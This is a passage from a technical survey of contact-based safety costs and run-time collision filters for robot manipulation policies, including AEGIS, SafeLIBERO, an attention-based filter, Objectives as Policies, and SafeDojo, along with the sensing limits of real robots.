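- **Neutral:** any other case.

The method infers contact partly from how the object moves. If an object is in the air and its acceleration differs clearly from gravity, somebody is probably holding it. If it moves along the ground in a way that friction alone can't explain, somebody is probably pushing it. A gap of less than 1 centimetre between person and object also counts as contact.

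The neutral band allows for errors in the recordings, which often show a gap between a hand and the object it is carrying. Suppose a box rises while the closest part of the body, the right palm, appears to be 3 centimetres away. The threshold for encouraged contact is then 3.5 centimetres, so the right palm is labelled as encouraged. The left palm, at 4 centimetres, is neutral, and a forearm at 12 centimetres is penalized. With a single cut-off at 3.5 centimetres, the method would penalize the left palm for touching a box that it was probably helping to carry.

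Xu and colleagues put these labels in the reward rather than in a separate safety cost. The figure loses reward if it misses an encouraged contact or makes a penalized one. To make a list of permitted contacts, a designer could include both the encouraged and the neutral ones.

In a test with a yoga mat, the figures followed the recordings about 3.5 times as long as figures trained with an earlier method. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't show how much the neutral band helped.

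The labels apply to body parts, not contact pairs, because the simulator's force readings don't identify what a body part is touching. If someone added a glass to the scene, a hand that should hold the box could earn the same credit by pressing on the glass. Xu and colleagues let the figure's body parts pass through each other so that a hand on the hip doesn't count as contact with the object, but they don't allow this for humanoid robots.

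Recordings also mix contacts the task requires with the person's habits. If the person closed a drawer with a hip, the robot earns reward for using its hip. If the person kept both forearms well away from the box, the robot loses reward for steadying the box with a forearm, even if that would be safer.

### Cost terms from a language model

If there is no recording, a language model can fill in the list from general knowledge about the task. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, give a vision-language model the instruction, an image, the positions of the objects and a library of 12 cost terms. The model divides the task into stages and, for each one, chooses cost terms and lists the objects the robot is meant to move.

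A planner then looks for motions with a low cost. It simulates 1,000 possible motions, each 1.2 seconds long, and combines them, giving the lowest-cost ones the most weight. The robot carries out the first 0.08 seconds of the result before the planner starts again.

#### The tool term

One term in the library is for tasks in which the robot has to use a tool on the target. It has two parts:

$$r = \bigl(M_{\text{robot},q},\;\; \rho\,(1 - M_{o,q})\bigr)$$

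Here $M_{\text{robot},q}$ is 1 if the robot touches the target $q$ at any point in the simulated motion, and $M_{o,q}$ is 1 if the tool $o$ touches it. The model sets $\rho$ to 1 to require contact between tool and target, or to 0 to leave it optional. If the task is to push a box with an eraser and $\rho$ is 1, the possible results are:

| What touches the box | $r$ |
|---|---|
| Only the eraser | (0, 0) |
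| Only the robot | (1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 1) |

This reverses the usual exemption, because the robot's fingers are not allowed to touch the target. Like the phase rule for drops, it also adds a cost when a necessary contact is missing. However, the term does not depend on how long contact lasts, so a finger that brushes the box once counts the same as one that pushes it all the way.

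#### Objects that the model did not name

In every stage, the planner also adds a fixed cost that penalizes large contact forces, fast or jerky motion, and any change in the position or orientation of a movable object that the model didn't name.

The model's list of objects therefore works like a list of exemptions for movement instead of contact. As with Agboh and Dogar's displacement cost, a jar that isn't on the list adds to the cost if it moves, whatever pushed it. The planner may still accept the added cost to make progress on the task.

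#### Experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: placing an eraser on a box, tilting a cup, pushing a box directly and pushing it with the eraser. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote ten programs for each task. In some tests, it also reviewed its own draft before the first simulated attempt. If an attempt failed, the model received six snapshots of it and revised the program. The table shows the share of programs that had succeeded after each number of revisions.

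| Revisions allowed | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 97.5% |

The library made a large difference. Without it, success before any revisions was only 20%, or 35% with self-review.

One failure resembles forgetting to remove an exemption. The task was to place the eraser and let go, but in the last stage the model had kept a term that rewarded holding it. A later revision removed the term, and the next attempt succeeded.

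Revisions are less likely to fix an overly broad exemption, because such an exemption doesn't make the task fail. If the model lists a glass that should stay where it is, the robot can knock the glass aside and still succeed, so the model never revises the program. Lu and colleagues report success rates but not how often the robot disturbed other objects, so their results don't show how common this error is.

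They also ran 20 of the programs that had succeeded in simulation on a real arm, each with two arrangements of the objects. The robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, including nine of the ten that used the eraser as a tool.

### Choosing obstacles from what the robot sees

The next two methods are safety filters that correct a VLA policy's actions at run time. They don't need a cost for the whole task, but they still need a list of the objects the robot may touch.

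#### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras provide its position and shape. The software encloses the carton in an ellipsoid and uses another ellipsoid for the robot's hand.

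If $h$ is the gap between the two ellipsoids and $\dot h$ is how fast it changes, the filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -10h$$

With a gap of 5 centimetres, the hand can approach at up to 50 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at zero the hand can't get any closer.

AEGIS in effect uses a forbidden list with one entry, the obstacle that a vision-language model selects. The target doesn't need an exemption because the filter guards only that obstacle. If the model selects the target by mistake, the robot can't grasp it, and the task fails. If the model selects a cereal box when a vase is in the way, the robot may complete the task and break the vase.

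To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each task has a version with an obstacle near the target (Level I) and another with an obstacle in the robot's path (Level II). Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

| Policy | Episodes without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, hand can't rotate | 18.7% | 50.9% |
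| π0.5 with AEGIS, hand can't rotate | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, full movement | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, full movement | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Success probably rose because the unfiltered policy often knocked over obstacles, which then got in the way of the target.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand won't hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right object and enclosed it completely. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in identifying, locating or measuring the obstacle. The filter also doesn't protect the forearm or other links from collisions.

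AEGIS did less well in a later test. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper about learned safety costs, added it to a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on collision-free demonstrations. Averaged over the 16 Level I tasks, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 64% to 82%, but task success fell from 52% to 32%. In a task with a mug and a pudding, adding AEGIS prevented every collision, but task success fell from 38% to zero. One possible reason, which Hu and colleagues also observed, is that AEGIS pushes the robot into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy doesn't recover.

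#### Reading the target from the policy's attention

An obstacle chosen at the start of an episode may move, and the target may change. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by updating the choice 20 times a second. Their filter exempts one object and treats all others as obstacles.

It finds the exempt object inside the VLA policy. The policy divides each camera image into small patches, and numbers called attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the next action. These weights come in many sets, called heads. Park and colleagues found that a few heads focus on the object the policy is about to approach, and their filter reads one of these heads. For each object $i$, it computes

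$$d_i = \frac{\text{attention on object } i}{\text{area of object } i \text{ in the image}}$$

with both quantities added up over the last few frames. Dividing by area keeps a large object from winning just because it covers more patches. The filter exempts the object with the highest score if its lead is big enough. Otherwise it exempts nothing, so the robot can't touch the target either until the attention becomes clearer.

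Park and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO and added a third level with moving obstacles. They compared the filter with a fixed one that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. Each cell shows the collision rate followed by the rate of success without a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed filter | Attention filter |
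|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 88% / 12% | 18% / 63% | 24% / 60% |
| In the robot's path | 77% / 20% | 24% / 56% | 31% / 54% |
| Moving | 76% / 21% | 71% / 26% | 27% / 56% |

With stationary obstacles, the attention filter did slightly worse than a filter with perfect information. It did much better when the obstacles moved. Like AEGIS, it protects only against collisions with the hand.

Some tasks require exempting more than one object. When a robot puts a bowl on a plate, the policy's attention moves to the plate while the fingers are still holding the bowl. A filter that exempts only the object the policy attends to therefore needs a separate rule for the held object.

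#### When the policy picks the wrong object

Suppose the instruction is to pick up the milk, but the policy reaches for the orange juice. The AEGIS filter keeps the hand away if the vision-language model has identified the juice as the obstacle, but if it has identified a bowl instead, the robot can grab the juice without any correction.

The attention filter has a more serious problem, because it relies on the policy that made the mistake. If the policy attends to the juice when the task calls for the milk, the filter exempts the juice and protects the milk, which would help the robot safely reach the wrong object.

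Park and colleagues didn't test this case directly, but they found a possible warning sign. In 80 episodes of longer tasks, they measured attention on the correct object early in the episode. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one has higher attention about 89% of the time. Low attention on the correct object could mean that the policy has chosen another object or is generally confused, and either would be a good reason to stop.

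A designer could add a second check by having a language model identify the target from the instruction. The filter would then exempt an object only if it matches both the language model's answer and the target indicated by the policy's attention. This would keep the robot away from the juice in the example, but it would cause some unnecessary stops when the language model is wrong.

### Predicting the cost from images

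*SafeDojo* trains a policy inside a *world model*, a network that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions, so the robot can make mistakes without breaking anything. Predicted video doesn't come with a contact table, so a second network estimates the safety cost. It takes a compressed version of the current scene and the next eight planned actions, and outputs the probability of a violation at each step.

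#### What counts as a violation

The second network learned from simulated episodes in SafeLIBERO. Its label for a step is 1 if the benchmark's contact check records a collision with an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. As *SafeDojo* acknowledges, the labels don't capture force or distance, so a near miss gets the same label as a wide detour. They also cover only contact with obstacles, so crushing the target doesn't count as a violation.

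For each group of tasks, the network trained on 750 episodes with a collision and 750 without. Given one step with contact and one without, it gave the higher probability to the step with contact 91–97% of the time, depending on the group.

The cost of an episode is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. If the network gives contact a probability of 1 in three steps and 0 in the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. A fourth step with a probability of 1 raises the cost to 0.25, which is over the budget.

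#### Results and the missing instruction

On Level I of SafeLIBERO, the trained policy succeeded without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method and 39% for the policy that both started from. On Level II, which neither had trained on, the two methods were practically equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

The difference was larger on real robots. Over five tasks with ten attempts each, SafeDojo's policy succeeded without touching the obstacle 70% of the time, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method. SafeDojo trained its policy on simulated collisions and 50 collision-free demonstrations of each real task, so it needed no real collisions. All five tasks had a box in the robot's path, so these tests don't show how the policy handles other kinds of obstacle.

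A learned predictor still needs a list, because somebody has to decide which contacts the labels count. The list is also harder to change afterwards, since correcting it means relabelling the data and retraining the predictor.

The predictor in *SafeDojo* also doesn't receive the instruction as a separate input. If a milk carton was always an obstacle in training and somebody later asks for the milk, the predictor may assign a high cost to reaching for it. ShieldVLA's image scores have the same weakness. Giving the predictor the instruction could help, but only if the same object was the target in some training episodes and an obstacle in others.

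### Detecting contact on a real robot

A simulator reports which two bodies are touching in every contact, but a real robot has to infer this from its sensors, and no common sensor identifies both bodies.

Cameras can identify objects and show when they move. But the hand often hides the point where it touches something, and a finger 1 millimetre from a glass looks much like one resting on it.

Joint torque sensors measure the torque at each joint. A difference between this and the torque the robot's motion should require suggests that something is pushing on the arm. A push on the forearm affects the joints between the forearm and the base but not the wrist, which helps to locate it. However, friction in the joints can mask a light touch, and if the robot underestimates the weight of a mug it is carrying, the extra weight looks like a collision.

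Touch sensors can detect light contact and show which part of the robot was touched. They work only where they are installed, which is often the fingertips and not the forearm. They also don't identify the object that made contact.

A robot could recognize contact between its forearm and a glass by combining touch or torque readings with a camera's estimate of what is nearby. If the glass and a cereal box are 1 centimetre apart and the camera's estimate is off by 2 centimetres, the robot may attribute the contact to the wrong object, which would make the safety cost wrong even if the list is correct.

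Lu and colleagues make up for the missing contact table by keeping a simulated copy of the scene and updating the object positions from cameras. The copy has a contact table, but its contacts may differ from the real ones. With a 3D-printed cup, the simulation predicted a stable grasp, but the real cup slipped. The researchers suspect that the simulated friction was wrong. The copy also treats every object as rigid, so it can't show a paper cup giving way under the fingers.

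AEGIS and the attention filter need only distances, because they are meant to stop the hand before it touches an obstacle. They can't measure how hard the hand is gripping the target.
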